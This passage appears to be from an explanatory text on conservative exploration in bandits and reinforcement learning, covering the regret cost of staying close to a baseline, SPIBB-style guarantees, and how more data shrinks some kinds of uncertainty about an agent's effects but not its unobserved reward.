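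This phase can last many rounds. With four alternatives, a 95% confidence level and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the agent must try an alternative whose average reward is 0.6 about 100 times before it can conclude that the average is above zero. At α = 0.1, those trials alone take about 1,000 rounds.

Regret against the best option over n rounds is of order

√(nK) + K/(αμ₀),

leaving out logarithms. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning and the second is the price of caution. For a million rounds with K = 4 and μ₀ = 0.5, ignoring constants as well, the ordinary cost is about 2,000.

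| Fraction the agent may lose (α) | First trial of a new option | Additional regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Round 10 | 80 |
| 0.01 | Round 100 | 800 |
| 0.001 | Round 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 0 | Never | No finite bound |

A cruder plan is to use the default until there is enough slack for all future experiments. This multiplies the ordinary regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which gives 40,000 at α = 0.1. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case, even one that only has to meet the requirement in the final round.

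At α = 0, using the default earns exactly the required amount, so the agent never builds up a surplus. Trying a new option that might earn nothing could therefore put it μ₀ behind. An agent that may never fall behind the baseline, even briefly, can't find out that another option is better unless it already has evidence that the option is at least as good. SPIBB gets this evidence from the variety in the baseline's past choices, such as the four options the trader has already tried at her own risk. The company has no such evidence because it has only ever run one website.

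*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the limit to each round separately, so the agent can't carry slack over from earlier rounds. If rewards can't be negative, the agent can still experiment by choosing an unfamiliar option with probability α and the default otherwise, which keeps its expected reward to at least (1 − α) times the default's.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that in tasks with many steps, returning to the baseline policy may not build slack immediately. An experiment may have left the agent in a position from which even the baseline earns little for a while, or permanently if the agent cannot recover.

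### Uncertain effects and unobserved rewards

When the owner can observe rewards and outcomes, more data leaves the adversary fewer plausible models to choose from, so a policy's guaranteed lead over the baseline can only rise, and departures that were too risky become safe. In Petrik and colleagues' formula, the model error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. For a problem with 25 states and four actions at 95% confidence, the error is about 0.7 after 100 observations of each action in each state, 0.07 after 10,000 and 0.007 after a million. In the limit, the largest guaranteed lead is the full gap between the baseline and the best policy.

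Only observations of the relevant action help in estimating its consequences. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) points out that data from a baseline policy may give a good estimate of the baseline's reward but little information about actions unlike the baseline's. For example, the owner couldn't use a million months of data on index funds to predict what a new kind of order would do.

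Hidden reward is different because more data on the observed reward does not reveal it. Suppose the SPIBB agent that picks stocks 90% of the time had learned from profits alone, with the rest of the goal unobserved. Its expected profit is 5.0, but it picks stocks 2.25 times as often as the trader. With k = 2 and only hidden losses, the adversary can subtract 4.5, which leaves the agent a guarantee of 0.5, compared with the trader's 2.0. More profit records would confirm the expected profit more precisely, but they would not change either guarantee.

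| What the owner doesn't know | Effect of more records of the same kind | What would reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| What an action does, with all outcomes observed | Shrinks the set of plausible models | More trials of that action |
| What an action does, when the human used unrecorded information | Locates the ends of the interval more precisely, but doesn't close it | A randomised trial, or a record of the missing information |
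| The hidden reward of an action | None | Judgements of the outcomes themselves |

The owner can reduce the uncertainty in the last row by judging a sample of outcomes herself, as in soft optimisation. The methods for uncertain effects then apply to the outcomes she has scored, but not to harm she would fail to notice.
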